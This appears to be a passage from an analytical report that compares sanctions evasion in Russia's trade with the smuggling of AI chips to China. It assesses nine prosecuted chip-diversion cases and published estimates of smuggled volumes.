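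China also charged Russia more for goods it made itself. Between 2021 and 2024, the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for other buyers, an increase of about 72% for Russia relative to everyone else, according to research by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported in The Moscow Times (2025). Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings grew by 76% in dollar terms while their volume fell by 13%, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the average price per bearing must have roughly doubled.

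Risinger and Hilgenstock give the largest estimate, that Russia paid China about 300% more for the listed goods in 2025 than China's other customers did. Some of that gap existed before the war. All of these studies also calculate price by dividing a shipment's value by its quantity, so a switch to better machine tools looks the same as a higher price for the old ones. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium was below 50% for most of the war.

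By these standards, the 40% premium on a B300 server at the end of 2025 was unremarkable. The premium of roughly 445% that sellers were asking in December 2026 is above the highest estimate for Russia. Machine tools are perhaps the nearest parallel. They are the only category on the battlefield list that Russia has bought more of since the controls began. In 2025 it paid China close to 300% extra for them because it had almost no other suppliers.

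### Fewer goods or a different route

When a government closes a route, trade on that route falls whether or not the buyer gets fewer goods. Researchers sometimes call a shift of trade to another route the "balloon effect", a term that *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) takes from earlier work on illicit markets. That paper simulates the effect for a hypothetical ban on aluminium, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it.

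A supplier's share of the trade can also grow without successful rerouting. China supplied 39% of Russia's imports of parts for radar, transmission and display equipment before the war and 81% by 2025, but its own sales of these parts fell by more than half. For every $100 million Russia had imported before the war, China now supplied less than $19.5 million. Since that was 81% of the total, Russia's imports had fallen to less than a quarter of their prewar level. By contrast, Chinese suppliers had replaced nearly all of the lost volume of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, by 2023.

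The sudden drop in imports of battlefield goods in 2022 came before the sanctioning countries agreed on their common list of priority items, so the list can't have caused it. Later measures are easier to assess. In February 2023 the EU banned exporters from sending dual-use goods through Russia to other countries. The number of dual-use shipments going missing then fell compared with other sanctioned goods, but not to zero. The ban made this method of diversion harder, but *Lost in transit* can't show how many traders found another way to divert goods.

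Threats to banks had mixed results. In December 2023 the United States gave itself the power to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. If sellers had suddenly faced a greater risk, the premium that China charged might have risen, but Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate increase. A more specific warning to Indian banks seems to have worked better. India's monthly sales to Russia of certain electronic components, cameras and navigation equipment rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to the association of Indian banks. Sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Malaysia's monthly sales to Russia of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million that August and were below $1 million for most of 2025.

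Banks matter in the European data as well. *Lost in transit* found much less rerouting of goods that traders usually buy with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. The buyer's and seller's banks both have to check who their customers are before issuing one.

The Indian drop closed a route, but it reduced total diversion only if Russian buyers didn't get the same parts elsewhere. Trade records can't show whether they did, because there are no figures from the UAE and none from Kazakhstan for that year after February.

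The best evidence of a real fall in diversion comes from European military goods. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues found in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the bans of 2022–23 raised the cost of trading with Russia by only 19%, far less than a fully effective ban would have. In early 2024 governments enforced the bans more strictly and put pressure on intermediary countries, and exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level. Direct exports had already stopped by then, so the further drop must have come from indirect routes. In March 2024 the EU also began requiring exporters of the most sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts, so we can't tell from the 8% figure how much these clauses contributed.

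CEPA, a US think-tank, notes that sanctioning governments have since paid more attention to companies outside Russia. The *Sanctions monitoring report April 2026* (2026) describes 120 new listings, including 17 people or organisations in third countries with links to Russia's military industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock's data end in 2025, so they do not capture any effect of these listings.

Imports can also fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Russia lets traders import many foreign brands without the trademark owner's consent. Imports under that scheme fell by 45% to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). Part of the fall came from Russia's own decision to remove products such as perfume from the scheme.

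### How the five predictions fare

The evidence for prediction 5, that trade moves when officials police a hub, is good on speed and much weaker on volume. Russian importers had new routes within two to four months. If chip traders are equally quick, their new routes would be running between mid-January and mid-March 2027, counting from when the November rule took effect. But the new routes through Russia's neighbours replaced less than a tenth of what Russia lost, and pressure on several intermediary countries at once seems to have shrunk the trade in European military goods.

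Dubai's history and Hong Kong's role in supplying chips to Russia both fit prediction 1, that diverted goods pass mainly through established hubs. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan don't fit it, because neither was an important trading centre. Traders used them because of their customs union with Russia and the roads that lead there. If the same is true of chips, a country's legal position may matter more than its warehouses, and the next route could run through a country that has never redistributed electronics on a large scale.

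Prediction 3, that small and new firms move most of the diverted goods, has some support. Dubai's trading companies were often small, and Chupilkin and colleagues found that many new firms began importing into Russia after the sanctions. But their evidence covers Russian buyers, so it is of little use for judging the age or size of the intermediaries abroad.

The evidence goes against prediction 4, that smugglers hide goods under ordinary descriptions. *Lost in transit* looked for exporters declaring banned goods as similar, permitted ones and found no sign that this mattered much overall. Most of the deception was about where the goods were going. Smugglers in Dubai often lied about the destination too. In 2001 a UAE company bought American radar parts after declaring that they were for the Bangladeshi air force, and sent them to Pakistan. The papers described the parts themselves correctly.

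Prediction 2, that diversion rises with the premium, is the hardest to test because prices and trade changed together. The study of trademarks offers a partial test. Some Western companies left Russia completely, while others stayed as far as the law allowed. Intermediaries handled a larger share of the brands that left, and mark-ups on those brands were higher. This fits the prediction, although a brand's departure made its goods scarcer and more profitable at the same time.

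Russian buyers could also buy Chinese substitutes for many of the goods they lost, which limited what they would pay a smuggler for the Western version. Chinese AI companies can buy chips from Huawei, but some are evidently willing to pay several times the factory price for a B300. They have a stronger reason to use smugglers than most Russian importers had, and far fewer sellers to buy from.

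## Whether the known chip cases fit the predictions

Because so few companies sell these chips, a smuggler gains a lot from having a contact at one of them. In two of the nine cases below, prosecutors accuse people who worked for Nvidia or for the server maker Super Micro. Most of the other seven look more like the older trades, with small companies, false papers and a stop in Malaysia or Singapore.

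Prosecutors have proved little of this in court so far. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In the Super Micro case, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The same article reports that the five cases include judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it mostly does not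 say which defendants these concern. Some of the other accusations may therefore have become convictions, and one may have become harder to prove.

| Case | Goods and value | Dates and places | Who handled the goods | How it came to light | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5bn of servers sold to a pass-through company; at least $510m allegedly diverted to China | 2024–25; United States, Taiwan, South-East Asia | Insiders at the maker, brokers and one large buyer | Trigger not public | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
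| Singapore fraud case | About $390m of servers | Charged early 2025; Singapore, Malaysia | Buyers who allegedly misled suppliers | Police investigation | Charges against three men |
| Earthmade Computer | Over $300m of servers | 2023–24; Malaysia, Singapore | California reseller | Trigger not public | Indictment, September 2026; arrest, October |
| Order with a false Thai end user | 750 servers for about $170m, never delivered | October 2023; Thailand (planned) | Two Americans and a partner from Hong Kong | The seller's checks stopped the order | Criminal complaints, March 2026 |
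| Hao Global | At least $160m of H100s and H200s, including failed attempts | October 2024 to May 2025; China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Texas shell company | Trigger not public | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Taiwan B300 case | 130 servers, about $72m at the factory price | Charged August 2026; Taiwan | Nvidia manager, Super Micro employees and others | Trigger not public | Indictment of nine people |
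| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Up to December 2024; Singapore, Malaysia | New US exporter | Review of export and business records | Criminal complaint |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | 72 servers, about $13m | 5 June 2026; from one Asian country to another | Unnamed syndicate | Customs inspection | Seizure |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s shipped; $3.89m received from China | September 2023 to November 2025; Malaysia, Thailand | Florida front company | Trigger not public; agents stopped two later attempts | Charges, November 2025 |

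These sums measure different things. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) adds four of the US cases together and gets about $974 million, but that total combines the value of servers with the wire payments Janford received, and it includes Hao Global's failed attempts. Based on Hsu's plea deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. At roughly $35,000 a chip, they would be worth about $62 million, so much of the $160 million worth of chips probably never arrived.

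Predictions 1, 3 and 4 describe a single scheme, so each case can be compared with them directly. Predictions 2 and 5 describe changes over time, so they can be tested only against the cases as a group.

| Case | 1: established hub | 3: small or new firm | 4: ordinary description of the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Partly | No | Partly |
| Singapore fraud case | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Earthmade Computer | Yes | Yes | No |
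| Order with a false Thai end user | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hao Global | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan B300 case | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| ALX Solutions | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Janford Realtor | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

### Hubs that needed no licence

Malaysia appears in five of the nine cases and Singapore in three, which fits prediction 1. But Malaysia's data centres would attract AI servers anyway.

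The recipients help to separate these explanations. According to the US Department of Justice, ALX Solutions sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 earlier ones, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment cited in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies have little use for AI servers, and a firm building a data centre would normally pay the seller itself, so Malaysia seems to have served as a hub in these two cases.

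In one order, Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, and sent them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers.

Dubai, one of the three classic hubs, appears in none of the nine cases. This is most likely because American exporters already needed a licence to send these chips to the UAE, but generally didn't need one for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. EconoTimes notes that the papers for the Los Angeles shipments appeared valid when the goods left the United States. If Lui had declared a buyer in Dubai, he would have had to apply to BIS for a licence first.

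Like the traders who reached Russia through its customs union with Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, chip smugglers seem to have considered the law when choosing their routes. They preferred places that already handled electronics, but only where the sale did not need US approval. Thailand fits this explanation better than it fits the original prediction, because it makes a lot of electronics but is less of a re-export centre than Singapore. It was the planned destination of the $170 million order, and Janford's chips allegedly went through Thailand as well as Malaysia.

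The customs union made Armenia useful for as long as the union lasted, but the US government can change a licence rule in a day, as it did for all three of these countries in November 2026.

### Small companies and one very large buyer

Five of the nine cases involve small or new intermediaries. ALX Solutions opened shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips that ALX allegedly exported. Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to the US attorney in Houston, whom Dennis quotes. Janford Realtor was nominally an estate agency, but "they weren't doing any real estate business there", the US attorney in Tampa said in FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

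By value, though, one buyer may account for most of the trade. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang, who managed Super Micro's Taiwan office, directed a company in South-East Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them for shipment to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors expressly allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks of April and May 2025.

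The true amount is probably higher. Epoch AI quotes the prosecutors' allegation in the indictment that the buyer could not store or use so many servers and that most went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion were diverted.

The cases in the table other than Super Micro total about $940 million, excluding ALX, which has no dollar figure, and the undelivered Thai order. Super Micro accounts for 35% of the combined total if only the $510 million counts, and 73% if the whole $2.5 billion does.

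Prediction 3 fails if large, long-established companies moved most of the chips. Super Micro is such a company, but prosecutors have not charged it, and they allege that the defendants deceived its compliance staff. The buyer, which the Justice Department identifies only as "Company-1", passed the servers on. If Company-1 was a young firm with little more than a rented warehouse, it resembles the abandonable traders of prediction 3 except in the size of its orders. The case is strong evidence against the prediction if Company-1 was an established technology company.

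At least one smaller case is also linked to a large firm. The investigation that caught Hsu also led to charges against Benlin Yuan, chief executive of the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Yuan allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics company get mislabelled Nvidia chips inspected and discussed giving US authorities false information about the customer.

### Insiders and would-be data centres

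Older hub trade gives little reason to expect smugglers to use insiders at the manufacturer. Anyone with money can buy a thousand phones, so a phone smuggler needs no help from the factory. But AI servers are scarce and the maker decides which customers get them, so an insider senior enough to vouch for a customer can be more useful to a smuggler than a warehouse in Singapore. According to prosecutors, the false documents in the Super Micro case were meant to win internal approval for the buyer's allocation.

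Taiwanese prosecutors describe something similar. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung charged nine people over 130 B300 servers, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan whom it called the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* as calling this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which leaves 56 that did not. At the price traders quoted in June 2026, all 130 would have sold there for over $140 million, about twice their factory price.

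In the Super Micro case, the pass-through company also had to look like a plausible end user. Thousands of AI servers are only useful in a data centre, so a buyer that claims to be their end user is in effect claiming to run one. The Singapore case may be similar. Epoch AI lists about 5,600 chips worth $140 million under the name Li Ming and about 10,000 worth $250 million under Aperia, a Singapore cloud company. The total is $390 million, which matches the value of the servers in the fraud case. If US suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, it would be another example.

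Large orders for AI servers tend to go to firms that present themselves as data centre operators, as the view that these servers are unlike ordinary goods predicts. But that view also predicts that the shipping papers will be accurate and the servers will stay where the papers say. In the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly presented itself as a data centre operator and re-exported the servers as a trader would.

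### Chips bought inside the United States

In the office server example, a distributor in Singapore ordered from a maker in California. In four of the nine chip cases, a US company instead obtained the chips in the United States and then sent them abroad. Hao Global bought from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Dennis. Fortune (2025) reported from the indictment that the people behind Janford found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another US company. They allegedly got chips and supercomputers from a man in Alabama.

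A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so the seller needs no export licence and can truthfully name an American customer on the invoice. The smuggler files the first document that has to name a foreign destination. A server maker that carefully screens every order from Malaysia would still miss these orders.

This may be happening on a larger scale than the prosecutions suggest. In November 2026 CBS News found that some US companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced AI chips to other companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of that trade may have been legal before the rules changed that month.

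### False users and false descriptions

Prediction 4 was that smugglers would hide chips among lawful goods and under ordinary descriptions. Two cases fit the part about descriptions. Hsu and others misclassified the chips in their shipping papers. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs officers found the 72 servers in Kuala Lumpur declared as computer components. In the Super Micro case, workers allegedly put the servers in unmarked boxes, but only for the last part of the journey.

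Lies about the end user or destination were more common. Prosecutors allege them in the Super Micro, Earthmade and Singapore cases and in the $170 million order. Hsu's shipping papers also misstated the recipients. This matches the Russian evidence, where traders mostly declared banned goods correctly but lied about where the goods were going.

The lie a smuggler tells probably depends on who has to believe it. A server maker knows what it is selling, so a buyer can deceive it only about who will use the machines. A customs officer in a third country sees a box and knows nothing about the original sale, so a false description of the goods is more useful there. Hao Global had bought its chips inside the United States, so it had to get them past export officers but no longer had to persuade a maker that they were going to a permitted country.

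None of the nine cases, as prosecutors and customs officials describe them, depended on mixing AI servers with other goods in a large consolidated shipment. Of the ordinary practices at re-export hubs, this one would make a few servers hardest to find, and it may be missing from the known cases because it works. Inspectors are more likely to notice 72 servers in one consignment than two on a pallet of office computers.

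The declared value of the Kuala Lumpur shipment is oddly low. Officials valued it at 52.92 million ringgit including duties and taxes, or about $180,000 a server. Earthmade had paid about $280,000 for each of its 27 servers, and a B300 server costs about $550,000 from the factory. The seized machines may have contained older or fewer chips, or the customs value may have been too low. Malaysian officials did not name the chips' maker, so it is hard to say which.

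It is also the only one of the nine cases in which a free zone is known to have played a central part. The cargo had arrived by air and was in the airport's free zone awaiting re-export when officers opened it. Counterfeiters and the Khan network used free zones much more. One possible reason is that many Asian countries charge little or no customs duty on computers, so a zone saves a chip trader less than it saves a cigarette or clothing trader. Another is that the false end user needs somewhere to install the servers, and a building in an industrial park is more convincing than an airport warehouse. Other shipments may have passed through free zones without prosecutors mentioning it, since using a zone is not what makes the sale illegal under US law.

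### What the cases show about premiums

The Super Micro figures seem at first to be strong evidence for prediction 2, that diversion rises with the premium. The $510 million of servers allegedly went to China over about three weeks, just after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and while buyers were looking for substitutes. Those servers made up a fifth of the buyer's purchases over two years.

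But the servers had to be ordered, built and sent through Taiwan first, so the buyer can hardly have placed most of those orders after the H20 decision. The release of Blackwell chips is a better explanation. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the diverted machines included B200s as well as H200s, and Epoch AI notes that the scheme moved to Blackwell chips when they became available. The case does fit a weaker form of the prediction, that smugglers choose the chips Chinese buyers most want.

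The other cases provide less evidence about prices. The partners in the $170 million order began planning in May 2023, five months before BIS tightened its rules, so the tightening can't have drawn them into the trade. Janford received $3.89 million from China. Even if all of that paid for the 400 A100s, it comes to less than $10,000 a chip, close to the ordinary price. Either the conspirators received other payments or they took a serious legal risk for very little profit.

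Deals that journalists documented inside China give a better idea of the premium. In Epoch AI's list, a broker called Leslie Zhou sold about 2,000 chips ordinarily worth $50 million for $103 million, a premium of 106%. Another, called Mike, sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%. The larger order had the lower premium, as one would expect if sellers spread their fixed costs over more chips. Two deals can't establish a pattern, though, and the buyers may have differed in how well they bargained.

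### Whether the routes moved

Singapore is the best place to look for movement between hubs, because its police made arrests in early 2025. The two US cases that involve Singapore concern shipments from 2024 or earlier, and no case in the table includes it as a stop for later shipments. Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, and eleven months later customs officers still found 72 servers there bound for another country.

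The cases do not clearly show a shift from Singapore to Malaysia, because Malaysia was already on the route. Earthmade and ALX used both countries at the same time, and the servers in Singapore's fraud case had gone on to Malaysia before the arrests. The Justice Department does not say where in South-East Asia the buyer in the Super Micro case was, and it could have been Singapore. Taiwan may not have been a new route in 2026 either, because Super Micro's servers had allegedly passed through it since 2024.

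The slow pace of prosecutions also makes recent changes in smuggling routes hard to see. English, one of the Americans in the Thai case, allegedly placed the $170 million order in October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges 29 months later. Earthmade received its last known payments from the Malaysian companies two years before Lui's arrest. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), the lawyer David Rybicki said that most such investigations take years. If smugglers opened a route through India this month, an American indictment might not describe it until 2028.

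Customs seizures become public much faster than American court records. Malaysia announced the airport seizure three weeks after the inspection. Seizures in countries outside the November 2026 rule will therefore be a more timely sign of whether the rule has moved the trade, but they will also depend heavily on whether customs officers there are looking for chips.

### Schemes that prosecutors don't see

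Six of the nine cases are American prosecutions, and all six involve someone who did business in the United States, where American agents can most easily arrest people, seize goods and demand records. Chang, who was charged alongside Liaw, is still beyond the reach of American agents. Zheng, the Hong Kong resident accused over the $170 million order, first appeared in court in California the day after being arrested, according to the US Department of Justice.

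A hypothetical example shows how much this could skew the known cases. Suppose 20 of 100 schemes have a participant in the United States, and investigators find 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. Then 10 of the 14 known schemes, or 71%, have an American participant, although only 20% of all schemes do. This is why the six American cases can't establish that most smuggling starts in the United States.

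Purchases by American shell companies are prominent in the known cases partly because they are the easiest to prosecute, which weakens one of the apparent differences between chips and older hub trade. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sells eight servers from stock to a customer in Shenzhen is closer to the wholesale model, and the sale would become known only if Malaysian officials, the server maker or a journalist noticed it.

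Prosecutors also have reason to prefer large cases. The smallest prosecuted scheme in Epoch AI's list is Janford's, with 400 chips. Reporters who looked for sellers inside China found a student who had brought in six chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60, as well as brokers who handled thousands. The court cases alone would therefore make the trade look more concentrated than it is. But a single scheme the size of Super Micro's can move more chips than hundreds of small ones, so the missing small cases may account for only a small share of the total.

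The bias affects prediction 1 in the opposite way, because some of Malaysia's prominence must come from the attention it gets. Since 2025, when Washington asked Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments, officials have had more reason to look for smuggled servers there than in most other countries. C4ADS found signs of diversion through India and Vietnam in other records, but neither country appears in these nine cases.

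Prosecutions are also a poor measure of how well sellers turn smugglers away, because successful concealment and effective prevention both result in few cases. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that the people behind the $170 million order "did not receive GPUs from us" and that its checks had worked. The public would probably never have heard of that refusal if investigators had not obtained the group's messages.

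Sun's cooperation may reveal more about the people American agents can't reach. The plea agreement requires Sun to provide information about a scheme that allegedly relied on brokers with customers in China, and to testify about it if prosecutors ask. Those brokers may have used other pass-through companies. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027, according to MLex's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. EconoTimes has since given 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date.

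## How much passes through hubs and whether trade records can show it

The nine known cases show how some smuggled chips travelled, but not how many others travelled the same way. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026, in the most detailed public count so far, that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It gave a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

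Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. A Blackwell B200 counts as more than two H100s.

According to Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the country's AI computing capacity at the middle estimate, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

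### From twelve allegations to a total

Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then be delivered to a user in China. Epoch AI counted chips separately at these two points, since the totals should roughly agree.

For the first count, it listed twelve allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case and the allegations about Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of that total.

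Epoch AI then lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and assumes that the reporting overall is about 80% accurate. Finally, it divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light. It repeats the calculation thousands of times with random values for each uncertain number, but one pass using the midpoints shows how the method works.

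| Allegation | H100-equivalents alleged | Counted at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten others | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 192,000 |

Multiplying 192,000 by 0.8 gives about 154,000. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times what they found.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
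|---|---|
| 10% | 1,540,000 |
| 25% | 616,000 |
| 60% | 257,000 |
| 80% | 193,000 |

Epoch AI's range for this count is 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000, so most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about the detection rate. Epoch AI based its middle value of 25% for that rate partly on studies of other crimes, including tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It puts the upper end of the rate at 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

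Dividing by one rate also assumes that undetected schemes are about as large as known ones. If investigators have already found the largest schemes, the ones they missed may add little. But one undiscovered scheme as large as the Super Micro case is alleged to be would add 141,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting sellers in China

For the second count, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a middleman. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with many more small sellers than large ones. If 75 sellers each sold 1,500 chips, they would sell 112,500. If middlemen handle 82% of the trade, the total would be about 137,000 chips.

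A few very large sellers can raise that figure a lot. The *Financial Times* reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips during the three months in 2025 when the US government barred H20 sales. Epoch AI's full calculation allows for sellers of that size and gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

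The weakness of this method is that it can count the same chips more than once. Chips that pass through three brokers can appear in the sales figures of all three. Caijing described forty or fifty people gathering at a Shenzhen hotel to find one server owner, and each of them might have told a reporter about the same machines.

The two counts are also not fully independent. Five of the twelve allegations appear in both, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale came from the Super Micro scheme. The counts' rough agreement is therefore only weak evidence that their order of magnitude is right.

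### Older and newer estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, thought smuggling was still fairly small. CNAS (2025) reached a very different conclusion about 2024. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. CNAS calculated that this implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

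Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates gives these medians, with 90% ranges for the chip counts.

| Estimate | Year | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 |
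| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more on computing capacity than on the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer chip models. They are not three independent confirmations, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

More recent figures mostly lead back to the same work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, very close to Epoch AI's chip count of 466,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relates a claim made to *The Information* by two people who know a former Megaspeed executive. They said she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. If true, one network moved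 a number of chips equal to about half of Epoch AI's total. It is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed had bought, so adding this claim to the Megaspeed allegation might count the same chips twice.

None of these estimates covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. If that share applied to Epoch AI's totals at the end of 2025, Chinese companies were renting very roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, comparable to what they had smuggled.

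Epoch AI also doesn't estimate what share of the chips passed through hubs. Its list of allegations gives a partial answer, since about 95% of the alleged capacity involves a buyer or a delivery in South-East Asia. But two cases account for nearly all of that capacity, and American agents and reporters have looked harder there than elsewhere. Many of the buyers also claimed to run data centres, so a server's arrival in Malaysia doesn't prove that it passed through the wholesale trade.

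### Two countries' accounts of the same trade

Customs records offer another way to look for the missing share, because the exporting and importing countries both record most shipments. In a method called mirror statistics, economists compare what one country says it exported to another with what the second says it imported from the first, and ask why the figures differ. This is how the trucks that disappeared on their way to Kyrgyzstan were discovered.

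*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because the senders had strong reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, while importers in China had no need to lie for most of that period.

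If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of eight-chip AI servers at $280,000 to $550,000 each, it would represent 47,000 to 91,000 chips. That is between a tenth and a fifth of Epoch AI's chip count, which is a significant share, but most of the estimated smuggling would still have taken other routes.

Honest trade also produces gaps between countries' records. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries don't, but this normally adds only a few per cent and can't explain a figure six times as large. The way countries record goods that pass through hubs is a bigger problem. When the twelve office servers reached a Jakarta hospital through Singapore, the United States recorded an export to Singapore. Indonesia may have recorded an import from the United States, because importing countries generally list goods under the country that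 made them. Indonesia's figures would then include twelve servers from the United States that are missing from American figures for exports to Indonesia.

The same convention can distort the Malaysian comparison in both directions. If an ordinary server is assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, China might record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. That would widen the gap without any smuggling. But China could count an AI server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as Taiwanese, which would leave it out of the gap.

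### Laptops and AI servers under one heading

Customs codes add another difficulty because they sort goods by type, not computing power. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under code 8471.50 and its separate cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Heading 8471 also covers laptops. Taiwan's shipments of computer equipment to Malaysia surged in early 2025. Smuggling is one possible reason, but buyers may also have been stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline, or factories in Malaysia may have been processing the equipment for other markets.

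Dividing a shipment's value by the number of machines helps distinguish AI servers from office laptops, which don't cost $280,000 each. This works only if the exporter has declared the goods and their value more or less correctly. In October 2026 Malaysia reported intercepting a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Because of that false description, an analyst searching the server codes would not have found the shipment.

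A lawful change in supply chains can look just like diversion in trade records. In 2025 China's imports of chip-making tools from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, and those from Singapore rose 17% to $5.7 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by over a third. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* connects this pattern with a shift in supply chains, and factories that move to Malaysia export from there.

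The totals are also too large for smuggling to stand out in them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone, with about 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and 10% in China. But smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so an error of a few percentage points in the estimate of lawful trade would be as large as the smuggled total.

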